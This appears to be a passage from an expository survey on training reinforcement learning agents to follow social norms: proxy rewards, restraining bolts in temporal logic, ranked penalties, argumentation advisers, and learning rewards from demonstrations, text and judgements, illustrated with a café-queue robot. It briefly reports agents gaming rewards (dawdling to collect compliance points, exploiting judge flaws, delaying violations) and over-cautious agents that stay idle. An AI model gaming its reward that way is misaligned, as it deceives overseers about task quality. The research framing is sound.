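Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, looked for stand-ins in data on human behavior. They had 96 people play 3,456 short games in pairs. One player controlled a pedestrian's speed and the other a car's, on paths that crossed. Each started with 50 points, lost some while speeding up or slowing down, and earned 50 for crossing first. A collision left the driver with −100 and the pedestrian with −150.

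In the games with the best joint scores, it became clear early who would go first, and one player pressed ahead while the other gave way. In games without collisions, the player with the better starting position or speed tended to go first. Yang and colleagues call these three features outcome predictability, value alignment and advantage awareness.

They measured predictability with a neural network that forecast whether the pedestrian would cross first, the car would cross first, or they would collide. Entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, was higher when the forecast was spread more evenly over the three outcomes. To measure value alignment, they added the two players' social value orientations, which should come to about 90° when one player presses ahead and the other gives way. They calculated these angles from the players' movements, so a player who went faster counted as more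 selfish.

Yang and colleagues then trained two reinforcement learning agents with the same network, training method and pool of opponents. The baseline agent was rewarded for its progress and its expected and final scores, and penalized for changing speed and risking collision. The other agent's reward also included the players' joint expected score and penalties for accumulated entropy above 5.27 and for a sum of angles that deviated from 90°.

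By the end of training, the average collision probability was about 0.15 for the baseline agent and 0.05 for the agent with the social terms. The angles added up to 75° and 90° respectively. Yang and colleagues then entered both agents in a tournament with eight other programs, in which every pair played 1,000 games in each role. The agent with the social terms had the highest individual score and the highest joint score. The baseline agent's individual score was also fairly high, but its joint scores were notably lower.

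The angles are weak evidence because the second agent was rewarded for them directly. The tournament is better evidence because its scores come from the rules of the game, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the social terms. Yang and colleagues also doubled the second agent's weight on collision risk, from 0.015 to 0.030, and cut its weight on progress from 0.035 to 0.025. Either change could make an agent more careful. They describe the new reward as covering all three principles, but its formula has no separate term for advantage awareness.

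Neither of these agents played against people, but a related program did. It was a small network that imitated a language model whose prompt stated the three principles. In games with 24 new participants, the network and the participant had joint scores 43% higher than those of human pairs.

### Can testing make up for hand-picked terms?

Designers choose each of these terms and its weight by hand. Vaglio and colleagues set their weights through preliminary training runs, and Yang and colleagues chose theirs by searching a grid of values. Guo and colleagues object that developers have to both tune a reward's parameters and understand how it reflects what people value.

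The results also come from a single setting. The entropy threshold of 5.27 is based on games that lasted about six seconds and is meaningless for a café queue. A distance limit can be applied in a café, but it doesn't detect queues. Under the 0.2-metre limit, a robot that jumped the queue while staying half a metre from everyone would incur no penalty for closeness.

Defenders of this approach can reply that a numerical term is easy to test and correct. Soualhi and colleagues found that raising the weight on closeness kept the robot further from people, but eventually made it so cautious that it reached its goal less often. A designer can choose a weight with that trade-off in mind. They also tested a cost that accounted for each pedestrian's walking direction, a common choice in older planning methods. With the same navigation method as before, among simulated people crossing a circle, the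 robot spent 11.7% of its time within 0.45 metres of someone under the directional cost and 6.6% under the plain one.

Tests can also expose a bad measure. Vaglio and colleagues scored robots on how often they stopped when someone was in front of them. An older rule-based planner scored 64.5% and their own best policy scored 32.4%, but the planner also ran out of time in 20.1% of episodes. They concluded that the planner's score came partly from freezing near people rather than from courtesy.

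This reply depends on how good the tests are. Soualhi and colleagues judged social behaviour by distance, time to collision and smoothness of movement, which are themselves stand-ins, and left a study of what people prefer to future work. The café robot's designer would also need to ask customers what they prefer.

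## Writing the norm as a logical rule and penalising violations

A rule about queueing can catch queue-jumping that a distance penalty misses. Some researchers, many of them at TU Wien, want designers to write such rules in a formal language and reduce the agent's reward whenever it breaks one. A café owner could then read the rule, check whether the robot had broken it, and ask for a different one. Neufeld and colleagues give transparency and auditability as reasons for stating norms explicitly. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan add in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024) that when norms are learned from examples, it is hard to collect enough demonstrations and to be sure that the people in them behaved properly.

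### From a theorem prover to a restraining bolt

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from logical premises, to decide when to penalise an agent. The method, called norm-guided reinforcement learning, relies on defeasible deontic logic, in which an exception can override a general norm. For each action, the prover receives the facts of the current state and all the norms. If it can prove that the norms forbid the action, the agent loses a fixed number of points.

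A designer can therefore write norms in abstract terms. Neufeld gave Pac-Man a duty to be benevolent and specified that eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person, which is not benevolent. The prover derived a ban on eating blue ghosts from these premises. In a small maze with one ghost, agents trained with the penalty ate an average of 0.142 ghosts per game, compared with 0.851 for agents trained only on the score. When the prover also blocked forbidden actions during play, the average fell to 0.001.

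When the prover blocked agents trained only on the score, without the penalty, they ate no ghosts but won 46.6% of their games instead of 68.5%. Neufeld compares this to a driver who learns only on arrival that the road ahead crosses private land, and has to turn back. An agent trained with the penalty can choose another route from the start.

The method had trouble with contrary-to-duty obligations. Once an agent had broken its main duty, the prover classed all of the agent's next possible actions as equally forbidden, so making amends was penalised as heavily as continuing the violation. The prover also had to run at every step of training, and the method did not cover norms with deadlines.

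The group's later work builds on a different device, the restraining bolt. In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018) named it after the fitting that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. The bolt is separate from the agent, has its own information about the world and its own logical rules, and influences the agent through extra rewards.

In one example, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party. The robot has the locations of the items and people. The bolt's rules are that everyone gets exactly one drink and one snack and that no minor gets alcohol, so the bolt also needs each person's identity, age and items already received. The robot learns without these facts, using the extra reward and a signal that tracks progress on each rule.

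De Giacomo and colleagues' restraining bolt rewards an agent for satisfying a rule. The 2024 paper's "normative restraining bolt" instead penalises the agent for violating a norm. The idea comes from the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 analysed an obligation as something whose violation necessarily leads to a sanction.

### The queue norm, step by step

For the norm "If there is a queue, join the back of it before you order," the labelling function has to supply three labels. The label *arrive* is true when the robot comes in and finds people waiting, *join* when it takes its place at the back, and *order* when it places an order.

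The designer then writes a violation specification, a formula that becomes true exactly when the robot has broken the norm. The language is linear temporal logic over finite traces, a logic for describing sequences of steps that come to an end, such as one coffee run. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic, including ◇ for "at some point" and U for "until". With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the specification is

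$$\Diamond\big(\textit{arrive}\wedge(\neg\textit{join}\;\,U\;\,\textit{order})\big)$$

In words: at some point the robot arrives to find a queue, and from then on it does not join until it orders.

Software can translate any such formula into a finite automaton, a machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states and changes state according to the labels it receives. The queue norm needs three states.

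| Current state | Event | Next state | Norm reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing owed | The robot arrives and finds a queue | Must queue | 0 |
| Must queue | The robot joins the back | Nothing owed | 0 |
| Must queue | The robot orders | Violated, then reset to "nothing owed" | −5 |

Other events do not change the state. If the robot walks straight to the counter, the automaton moves to "must queue" at the door and to "violated" ten steps later, when the robot orders. The robot's return is then 10 − 1 − 5 = 4, compared with 6 for queueing.

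The robot also has to know the automaton's state. Standing at the counter is fine for a robot that has queued and costly for one that has not, but the two situations may look identical to its cameras. The bolt therefore adds the automaton's state to the robot's own state. In this enlarged state space, the reward for action *a* in state *s* is

$$R'(s,a)=R(s,a)-\sum_i r_i\,v_i(s,a)$$

where *R* is the task reward, *rᵢ* is the penalty for norm *i*, and *vᵢ* is 1 if the action completes a violation of that norm and 0 otherwise. This reward depends only on the current state and action, so ordinary Q-learning works, even though the norm concerns a whole sequence of events. The same trick would handle the custom of tipping once per visit.

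The memory enlarges the state space, since every norm multiplies the number of states by the size of its automaton. Five norms with three-state automata could make the state space 3⁵ = 243 times as large.

Resetting the automaton matters when the robot can break a norm more than once. Without a reset, a robot that pushed in to get one coffee would keep losing points whatever it did afterwards, so it would have no reason to queue for the next coffee.

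The wording of the norm needs care as well. Under the formula above, the robot could join the back of the queue for a single step and then walk to the counter. To prevent this, the designer can add a maintenance obligation, which requires the robot to keep something up until a deadline. Here, a robot that has joined must stay in line until its turn:

$$\Diamond\big(\textit{join}\wedge(\neg\textit{turn}\;\,U\;\,\neg\textit{in line})\big)$$

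After a violation of this kind, the automaton returns to its previous state because the obligation still applies. The robot therefore receives another penalty for each further step it spends in violation.

### Why paying for compliance fails

Most norms are conditional, and in logic a conditional rule holds whenever its condition is false, so an agent that earns rewards for keeping such a rule earns them even when the condition isn't met. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) gives the example of a rule that vehicles must stop if there are pedestrians at a crossing. A car that earned points whenever this rule held would earn them on an empty road, and might drive around to collect more instead of going to its destination. In TU Wien's *AI learns to obey laws*, Agata Ciabattoni, one of the researchers, explains that rewarding compliance works well for safety constraints but not for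 conditional norms.

A larger reward does not solve the problem, as Neufeld and colleagues show with a small example in the 2024 paper. A merchant earns 50 points for collecting wood or ore and 100 more for each item it delivers to market. A rule forbids it to cut wood, and it receives *r* points for every step at which it is not breaking the rule. With a discount factor of 0.9, consider three policies that start in an area where bandits attack:

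- Comply: collect only ore and reach the market after ten steps.
- Cut wood: collect both and reach the market just as quickly, losing one payment of *r*.
- Dawdle: stay among the bandits for 15 steps, collecting *r* each time, and lose 50 points at the end.

Cutting wood brings in 50 points at once and 100 more six steps later, so complying is better only if

$$r>50+100\times0.9^6\approx103.14$$

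But a merchant that dawdles receives *r* five more times than one that complies. Complying is better than dawdling only if *r* is below about 59.99. No value of *r* satisfies both conditions, so the merchant will either break the rule or never finish its journey.

Suppose the designer instead deducts *r* points for cutting wood and pays nothing for compliance. The penalty still has to exceed 103.14, but dawdling no longer earns a reward, so the penalty has no upper limit. Complying is worth about 75 points and dawdling about −10, however large the penalty is.

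This argument depends on the discount factor and might not hold if the designer chose a different one. Neufeld and colleagues reply that the designer may already have tuned the discount factor for the agent's main task.

### Exceptions and amends

The 2024 paper writes a permission as a reward that cancels a penalty. If the robot loses 5 points for pushing in, the designer can add a formula that gives it back those 5 points when it goes ahead of someone who has waved it on. In one of the paper's tests, the merchant lost 100 points for cutting wood but got them back if it had no wood yet. It cut wood once and then stopped.

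Each contrary-to-duty obligation has its own formula and penalty. To give the café robot a reason to make amends, the designer can add a formula that becomes true when the robot has pushed in and then orders without first going to the back. If the penalty for this second violation is 5 points, the robot scores higher by going to the back, because it loses only 4 points for the extra wait. Queueing in the first place is still better, since it avoids both penalties and the extra wait.

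The two duties need separate formulas. If a designer joined them into one formula, breaking the main duty would make the whole formula false, and nothing the robot did afterwards could make it true again. With separate penalties, Chisholm's puzzle does not arise, because the robot only has two penalties to add up.

Neufeld and colleagues tested this with a merchant that lost 5 points for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to hand over its goods when bandits attacked. They forced it to cross one dangerous area, where it handed over its goods. It went around a second dangerous area, even though it could have collected more by crossing it.

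### How large the penalties should be

Neufeld's 2022 paper proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies count as compliant. If the designer doubles the penalty for every violation, the policy with the lowest total penalty stays the same. But the size does matter when the agent adds its penalties to a task reward, and in the 2024 paper Neufeld and colleagues had to find suitable values by trial and error.

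Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, a paper from 2025, let the designer rank the norms instead and leave the penalties to an algorithm. They call the result an ordered normative restraining bolt. It uses multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), in which an agent learns separate values for separate goals. For each norm *i*, the agent learns a function *Qᵢ* that estimates future violations, counting −1 for each and discounting later ones. It then chooses the action with the highest value of

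$$Q(s,a)+r_1Q_1(s,a)+\cdots+r_NQ_N(s,a)$$

where *Q* is the value of the task. Because the norms have separate functions, the designer can also switch one off after training.

The algorithm first finds the policies that would be best under at least one choice of penalties, a set known as the convex hull. It then goes through the ranking in order, keeping the policies that violate the top norm least, then those among them that violate the next norm least, and so on, and considers the task last. Finally, it uses linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the smallest penalties that make the selected policy the best one.

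In the café, the hull contains only two policies, pushing in and queueing, and the smallest suitable penalty is just above the 3 points that pushing in saves.

The paper proves that if every state offers at least one action that is best for all the norms at once, some policy minimises the discounted number of violations of every norm. This condition fails when norms conflict. For example, if the queue stretches across the fire exit, the robot cannot both keep its place and keep the exit clear. For such cases, the paper proves that a policy that follows the ranking always exists, and that any policy that is optimal under the computed penalties follows it.

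Discounting weakens both guarantees. With a discount factor of 0.9, a violation 20 steps from now counts only 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12 times as much as one now, so an agent can improve its score by delaying a violation. Alcaraz recommends a discount factor of 1 for violations in tasks that are sure to end, so that distant violations count in full.

The ordered bolt handled a conflict between two norms in the merchant's world. The higher-priority norm was to reach the market before sunset and the lower was to avoid dangerous areas, but every route to the market crossed a dangerous area. When the merchant had only the lower norm, it circled near its home until time ran out. When it had both, it crossed the dangerous area it could not avoid and went around a second one, although going through that one would have brought in more resources.

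The algorithm set the penalties at 15.5 for missing sunset and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The norm against entering dangerous areas ranks lower but has the larger penalty, presumably because the merchant already earns points for reaching the market and loses earnings by going around the second dangerous area. The size of a penalty therefore doesn't show how important the norm is.

Computing these two numbers took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory. In the worst case, the number of policies in the hull is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With five actions and 100 states, the hull could contain about 10⁷⁰ policies.

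### When the top norm crowds out everything else

In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues applied the method to the full game of Pac-Man, where they could neither compute the hull nor keep a strict ranking. They illustrate the problem with strict ranking using a self-driving car whose top norm is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some risk of a collision, and under a strict ranking no number of completed trips can make up for that risk, so the car stays in the garage, where the risk is zero.

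In 2022, Neufeld trained a Pac-Man agent in a larger maze to put the norm against eating ghosts strictly before its score. The agent stayed at its starting position, where it had no chance of eating a ghost.

The 2026 paper softens the ranking. It searches for penalties that give policies a high value of

$$\zeta=\frac{\text{average score}}{\text{highest possible score}}+\sum_i b^{\,w(i)}c_i$$

where *cᵢ* is 1 if the agent never violates norm *i* and 0 if it does so as often as possible, and *w(i)* is larger for more important norms. The designer chooses the number *b*. A very large *b* amounts to a strict ranking, while *b* = 1 gives all the norms equal weight.

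Suppose one policy scores 0.99 on the top norm and 0.5 on the one below, while another scores 0.98 and 0.9. Their game scores are equal, and the norms' ranks *w* are 2 and 1. With *b* = 10, the norm terms add up to 99 + 5 = 104 for the first policy and 98 + 9 = 107 for the second. The second policy scores higher because its large gain on the lower norm outweighs its small loss on the top one. Above *b* = 40, the first policy scores higher. In Pac-Man, raising *b* made agents follow the top norm only slightly better and break the lower one much more often.

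Neufeld and colleagues used *b* = 10 and tried 100 combinations of penalties for each set of norms, training five policies for each combination. Training a policy for 20 million steps took about five hours on one processor core, so a full search with policies of that length would take about 2,500 core-hours. That is still a lot of computation, but the search doesn't require a model of the game.

They trained agents with deep Q-networks (DQN), which use a neural network to estimate the values in Q-learning, and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly. Each row of the table gives averages over 20 policies. They trained these policies with the method that worked better in the search and tested each one for 10,000 games.

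| Norms | Method | Games in which Pac-Man missed the deadline | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 65% | 3.71 | 84% | 1,490 |
| Eat no ghosts | DQN | – | 0.009 | 93% | 869 |
| Eat no ghosts except blue ones | DQN | – | 0.053 | 90% | 1,214 |
| Eat a ghost before scoring 100 | PPO | 6% | – | 83% | 1,441 |
| Eat a ghost before scoring 100; otherwise eat none | PPO | 4% | 1.03 | 82% | 909 |
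| The same, and give up a turn after eating one | PPO | 3% | 1.10 | 90% | 1,030 |

For the agents with no norms, the table counts every ghost as forbidden. Those agents earned about 740 points per game from ghosts. The agents that were not allowed to eat any ghosts scored only about 620 points less, so they played the rest of the game as well as the agents with no norms, or slightly better.

The last two rows are more impressive because the norms conflict. The deadline had priority, so the agents should have eaten exactly one ghost per game, which is close to what the PPO agents did. They also gave up a turn after nearly every ghost they ate.

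The penalties alone were not enough to produce this result. With the same penalties for the two conflicting norms, DQN agents missed the deadline in 41% of games and won only 18%. The 2025 theorems apply to optimal policies, and a neural network may learn a policy that is far from optimal.

Agents also made too little use of permissions. PPO agents that were allowed to eat blue ghosts ate only 0.73 of them per game, compared with 1.82 for PPO agents with no norms. The agents with norms probably had difficulty telling the ghosts apart, and so avoided some they were allowed to eat. A café robot with the same problem would wait even when someone signalled it to go ahead.

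Under the full ban, the penalised agents ate 0.005 forbidden ghosts per game with PPO and 0.009 with DQN. Two competing methods, which use a logic program to plan corrections to an agent's behaviour, had previously reached 0.06 and 0.19. When eating blue ghosts was allowed, all the methods had about the same number of violations.

Agents that learned from images of the screen rarely broke the simple ban, averaging 0.0009 violations per game. But training from images failed for the conflicting norms. The penalty for missing the deadline comes long after the decision not to eat a ghost, and the agents could not learn the connection while also losing points for eating ghosts.

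### Advisers who argue about whether a norm applies

A violation specification has to list its exceptions in advance, and people may disagree about them. Alcaraz's thesis, also from 2026, addresses this with a system called π-NoCCHIO, which gives each interested party an artificial adviser. Each adviser consists of a list of arguments, the facts that trigger them, and a record of which arguments defeat which others.

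In the thesis's main example, the agent is a taxi and a norm forbids stopping on the road. The taxi company's adviser argues that a taxi may stop to pick up a customer. The adviser for law enforcement replies that there is a parking space nearby. A component called the judge puts these arguments in a graph. It accepts every argument that has no attackers, rejects the arguments that the accepted ones defeat, and repeats this until nothing changes. Nothing defeats the argument about the parking space, so the exception fails and the norm applies. The judge then returns −1 for a violation if the taxi has stopped, and 0 otherwise.

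In a café, the owner's adviser might argue that the robot may skip the queue because it is collecting an order its user has already paid for. The customers' adviser could reply that such orders have a separate shelf.

When the arguments are deadlocked, the judge uses a ranking of the advisers to decide. If the ranking doesn't settle the matter, the judge treats the norm as not in force, which favours the agent.

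Because Alcaraz objects to trading norms off against rewards, π-NoCCHIO never subtracts violations from the task reward. The agent learns one estimate of its future reward and another of its future violations. Suppose a customer is waiting at the roadside, the speed limit is 50 km/h and there is a parking space nearby:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 100 | 1 |
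| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The agent keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations and picks the one with the highest reward, which is to drive on at 50 km/h. This gives avoiding violations lexicographic priority over reward, so the objection from the example of the car in the garage applies here too. Alcaraz therefore offers a version with a tolerance, in which an agent with a tolerance of 0.3 would accept an action with 0.2 expected violations if it brought a higher reward.

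In tests on a 10 × 10 grid, the strict agent earned 77 of a possible 79 points without breaking any norms. On another map, an agent with a tolerance of 1 took a shortcut across the pavement, committing one violation and earning more than the strict agent. In a third test, the strict agent engaged in norm avoidance by waiting until evening, when an exception allowed it to speed.

The advisers are needed only during training. A company can remove them before selling the robot, which keeps each party's arguments private, and reconnect them after an accident to help investigators see which norms applied. The norms are therefore easier to audit than the agent, because the advisers can show that a norm was in force but not why the trained policy broke it.

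### Who supplies the rules and the labels

All of these systems assume that someone has already stated the norms and connected them to what the agent can sense. *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2019) separates these two jobs. It describes a shop as an institution with roles, actions and objects, and states norms in those terms, such as that a buyer must pay with cash. A separate grounding specifies which robot or person is the buyer and which movements count as paying. A designer can reuse the norms in another shop by changing the grounding. For the café robot, much of the difficulty lies in the grounding, because someone has to decide whether a customer who has gone to get a napkin is still in the queue.

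Neufeld and colleagues treat labelling as a separate problem, which object recognition might solve. They acknowledge that wrong labels cause undeserved or missing penalties, which slow training and make the policy worse.

The café example shows how accurate the labelling function must be. Let *p* be the chance that it detects a violation when the robot pushes in, and *q* the chance that it falsely reports one when the robot queues. With a penalty of 5, pushing in is worth 9 − 5*p* and queueing is worth 6 − 5*q*, so the robot queues only if *p* − *q* is greater than 0.6. If the function detects 70% of violations and falsely reports one 15% of the time when the robot queues, the robot learns to push in. Raising the penalty to 10 would lower the threshold to 0.3, but the robot would lose twice as much reward for each false report.

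Specifying the rules also takes a lot of work. Alcaraz notes that people usually have to write the norms by hand, and that finding the reasons that suspend a norm or bring it back into force may be even harder. The thesis proposes an algorithm that extracts these reasons automatically, but it has to learn them from a set of past decisions.

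## Learning the reward from what people do and judge

Stand-ins and logical rules both require the designer to know what the norm is. Many researchers prefer to have the agent learn its reward from people, who can often show or recognise good conduct without being able to define it. Malle and colleagues found that recognising norms is easier than listing them. When they asked people to type the prescriptions for a scene, on average 77% named the most common one and fewer than a quarter named the tenth most common. When people were given a list instead, nearly everyone recognised the scene's prescriptions, though people also accepted about half of those from other scenes.

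### Rewards from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from recorded behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. Koev (2026), in *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, a master's thesis on self-driving cars, points out that infinitely many rewards will do. One of them is zero everywhere, because every policy is then equally good. A common remedy is to assume that people usually, but not always, choose the better option, so that the probability of a route τ rises with its total reward *R*(τ):

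$$p(\tau)\propto e^{R(\tau)}$$

The method then picks the reward that makes the recorded routes most probable.

Suppose café customers dislike waiting as much as the robot does, and pushing in costs them an unknown amount *c*. Pushing in is then worth 9 − *c* and queueing is worth 6, so the share of customers who queue should be

$$\frac{e^{6}}{e^{6}+e^{9-c}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{3-c}}$$

If 95% of them queue, *c* is about 5.9. A robot penalized 5.9 points for pushing in will queue, because pushing in saves it only 3 points.

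Real environments have too many routes to list. Peschl (2021), in *Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used an adversarial method, in which two networks train against each other. One is the agent's policy π. The other, the discriminator, estimates the probability that an action *a* in state *s* came from a human demonstrator and not from the agent:

$$D(s,a)=\frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a)+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

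Here *f* is a learned score. Suppose the robot currently joins the queue with probability 0.2 and pushes in with probability 0.8, and *f* is 0 for joining and −3 for pushing in. The discriminator then assigns an 83% probability that a joining action came from a human, and 6% for pushing in. Training adjusts *f* to better distinguish human actions from the agent's, while the agent changes its policy to act more like the demonstrators.

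Peschl's agent also had a known task reward *r*₀. At each step it received

$$\lambda\big(f(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)\big)+(1-\lambda)\,r_0(s,a)$$

where λ sets the weight of the learned part. The agent earned its task reward by spending time on one tile of a burning warehouse, where lost workers needed rescuing. In ten demonstrations, people mostly went to the workers and ignored the tile. With λ = 0.1, the agent learned to rescue the workers and still earn its task reward. The demonstrators therefore only had to show the norm, and ordinary reinforcement learning took care of the task. Peschl assumed that the demonstrations were consistent with each other, and warned that conflicting norms would make the learned reward inaccurate.

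Guo and colleagues dealt with norms that apply only in some circumstances. Their learner separates the agent's state *s*, such as its position, from the context *c*, such as whether a party guest wants a drink. It learns a reward *Rₖ* for each norm and one for the task, *R*₀, along with an activation function φ that divides a total weight of 1 among them:

$$R(s,c)=\sum_k\varphi_k(s,c)\,R_k(s)$$

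In a café, the queueing norm should get a large weight when people are waiting and almost none when the place is empty. Computing time grows linearly with the number of norms, rather than exponentially with the number of circumstances.

They tested this with a simulated waiter that had to reach the kitchen, serve guests who wanted something and keep away from those who didn't. After training on 500 demonstrations, it behaved much like the expert. In a harder test, a supply car had to meet a marathon runner at a supply point, but only if the runner was stopping to rest. With five supply points, the method learned when to help and rarely interrupted the runner. An older method, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, helped less often and did not learn to tell whether the runner was stopping.

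Guo and colleagues used computer-generated demonstrations and assumed that these complied with the norms. They also assumed that the agent's actions do not affect the context, but in a café, a robot that pushes into a queue changes who is waiting and for how long.

### Rewards from text

Demonstrations take time to collect, and they don't necessarily show how important it is not to do something. For these reasons, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, used written descriptions of behaviour instead. They used a classifier trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic strip in which Goofus always misbehaves and Gallant always behaves well. The classifier was up to 90% accurate on the comic and about 84% accurate on two other collections of text. *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*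 (2020) used the same classifier to train a language model.

Al Nahian and colleagues used the classifier's score as a second reward in three small text-based worlds. In one, a post-office clerk earned points for stamping forms and missed out on some of them by stopping to help someone. Two agents multiplied their task reward by the classifier's output. They hardly ever helped, because helping earned no task reward and the product was therefore zero whatever the classifier's score. A third agent left its task reward unchanged and used the classifier to re-rank its possible actions before it chose one. It helped much more often and earned about 40% of the highest task score observed.

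Multiplying the rewards worked better in a world where a superhero had to stop a bank robbery. The quick way was to beat an informant and shoot the robber, and the slow way was to do the informant a favour and talk the robber into surrendering. An agent without the classifier favoured the violent route, while the two that multiplied the rewards almost always took the peaceful one. Both routes led to task reward, so there was a reward on either route for the classifier's output to multiply.

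The classifier was weak. On average it gave "annoy teammates" a normative score of 0.345, compared with 0.363 for "help teammates", and it rated "go south" as worse behaviour than "shoot robbers". Wording also affected the agent's behaviour. Al Nahian and colleagues used three sets of descriptions for the same actions, and with one of them the superhero mixed peaceful and violent methods.

Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, used a much larger judge but did not include its judgements in the reward. Their agent, GALAD, plays text adventure games, some of which award points for breaking into a house and stealing. The judge was Delphi, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations. Consulting Delphi at every step would have taken too much computation, so they used it beforehand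 to train a model one hundredth its size that proposes actions.

The smaller model learned from records of other games. Training weighted each recorded action by 1 − *P*(bad), where *P*(bad) is Delphi's probability that the action is bad. An action with a *P*(bad) of 0.9 counted a tenth as much as one with a *P*(bad) of 0, so the model rarely learned to propose actions that Delphi judged likely to be bad. GALAD then chose among the proposed actions and learned from the game score alone.

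Across 25 games, GALAD did 25% less harm relative to its progress than the earlier agent that scored best on that measure, and it got 4% further than the earlier agent that progressed the most. None of the agents played well, and GALAD completed only 3.76% of the average game. A version that subtracted a penalty from the game score for unacceptable actions did worse on both measures, with a harm score of 1.53 instead of 1.26 and a completion rate of 2.45%. That version used a smaller judge, so the comparison is not entirely fair, but the result is still evidence against putting such verdicts into the reward. Ammanabrolu and colleagues think the extra penalty forces the agent to balance two objectives during training and makes learning noisier.

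### Rewards from judgements

A reward model is a network that learns to predict people's verdicts on an agent's behaviour. Usually people see two examples and pick the better one. The model then learns scores *R* that fit their choices, so that the probability of preferring A to B is

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{R(B)-R(A)}}$$

Researchers were already using human preferences to shape the rewards of game-playing agents in 2017.

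If 90% of viewers prefer a video of the robot queueing to one of it pushing in, the two scores differ by ln 9 ≈ 2.2. If 99% prefer it, they differ by about 4.6. The gap depends on how many people agree and is a poor measure of how strongly they feel. A small fault that everyone notices can therefore lower the robot's reward more than a serious one that divides opinion. The designer also has to scale these scores against the task reward, since a gap of 2.2 would not outweigh the 3 points that pushing in saves.

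In recent systems, language models often supply the judgments. In *Sotopia-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) trained a model for conversations, such as negotiations, in which each participant has a private goal. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, first held these conversations with itself, then read each finished conversation and rated how much every remark had contributed to the outcome. A reward model with 7 billion parameters learned to predict these ratings from the conversation up to that point. The conversational model, which was the same size, learned to make remarks that the reward model scored highly.

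Judging each remark in light of the whole conversation greatly improved the trained model's performance. On the hardest scenarios, it scored 7.81 out of 10 for achieving its goal, compared with 6.69 when GPT-4o rated each remark without seeing what came next. A model that had only imitated GPT-4o scored 6.76.

GPT-4o can score a conversation on seven criteria, including keeping secrets and following social rules. Yu and colleagues' final reward averages only three of these: achieving the goal, maintaining the relationship and gaining knowledge. The table compares the trained model with the imitator across all scenarios.

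| Criterion | Range | Imitation only | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieving the goal | 0 to 10 | 7.80 | 8.57 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | 3.08 | 3.81 |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | 4.56 | 6.00 |
| Keeping secrets | −10 to 0 | −0.09 | −0.61 |
| Following social rules | −10 to 0 | −0.06 | −0.08 |

The model improved on every measure in its reward but became worse at keeping secrets. Its score for following social rules hardly changed, but with two of the three other weightings that Yu and colleagues tried, the social rules score fell to about −0.3 and the secrets score fell below −1. Rewarding social skill therefore does not necessarily reward compliance with norms.

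The final model's advantage was also smaller in people's ratings than in GPT-4o's. People gave it 5.89 for achieving its goal and gave a version trained on the goal alone 5.80, a difference of 0.09, compared with 0.60 in GPT-4o's ratings. On individual remarks, GPT-4o's ratings correlated with those of four human annotators at 0.64 to 0.77, while the annotators' ratings correlated with each other at 0.72 to 0.93.

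Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, All Roles*, did include social rules in the reward. A single model plays every participant, and GPT-5 scores each one on all seven criteria at the end of the conversation. Jiang and colleagues trained the model on about 3,200 conversations. In conversations with its untrained version, the trained model scored higher than Yu and colleagues' model did in the same test. However, GPT-5 models served as judges in both training and testing, so some of the gain may reflect what such judges tend to score highly. Jiang and colleagues report that the model sometimes exploited flaws in the reward, and they filtered out low-quality turns to limit this.

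A single score at the end of a conversation does not show how much each remark contributed. *SAVOIR* (2026) addresses this with Shapley values, a method from game theory that credits each contributor with the average amount it adds across all possible combinations of the others.

In robot navigation, the judge also has to interpret what the robot sees. Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao (2026), in *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation*, include evaluation among the possible uses of vision-language models, which take both images and text. They think the main difficulty is turning such a model's reasoning into safe movement in real time. Kawabata, Zhang and Xiao (2025), in *SocialNav-MoE*, chose a small vision-language model because large ones are too slow and use too much energy for many robots. They fine-tuned it with a reward for semantic similarity, or closeness in meaning.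 Such a reward can treat "wait behind the last customer" and "join the back of the line" as the same answer, though they share few words.

### Are the customers obeying a norm?

People who queue may be obeying a norm, or they may be in no hurry. Malle and colleagues object that neither an ordinary reward function nor even sophisticated inverse reinforcement learning distinguishes a community's norms from other people's personal preferences. An ordinary reward function also mixes up rewards for intentions with rewards for outcomes. Alcaraz objects more broadly that learning from data or by trial and error offers no guarantee of what the system has learned.

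The estimate of 5.9 for pushing in assumed that customers dislike waiting as much as the robot does. Let *v* be what each step of waiting costs them. Queueing takes 30 extra steps, so if 95% of them queue,

$$c-30v=\ln 19\approx2.94$$

The recordings reveal only this difference, and several explanations fit equally well.

| How customers feel about waiting | *v* | Implied cost of pushing in, *c* | What the robot does with that penalty |
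|---|---|---|---|
| They dislike it as much as the robot does | 0.1 | 5.94 | Queues |
| They don't mind it | 0 | 2.94 | Pushes in, gaining 0.06 |
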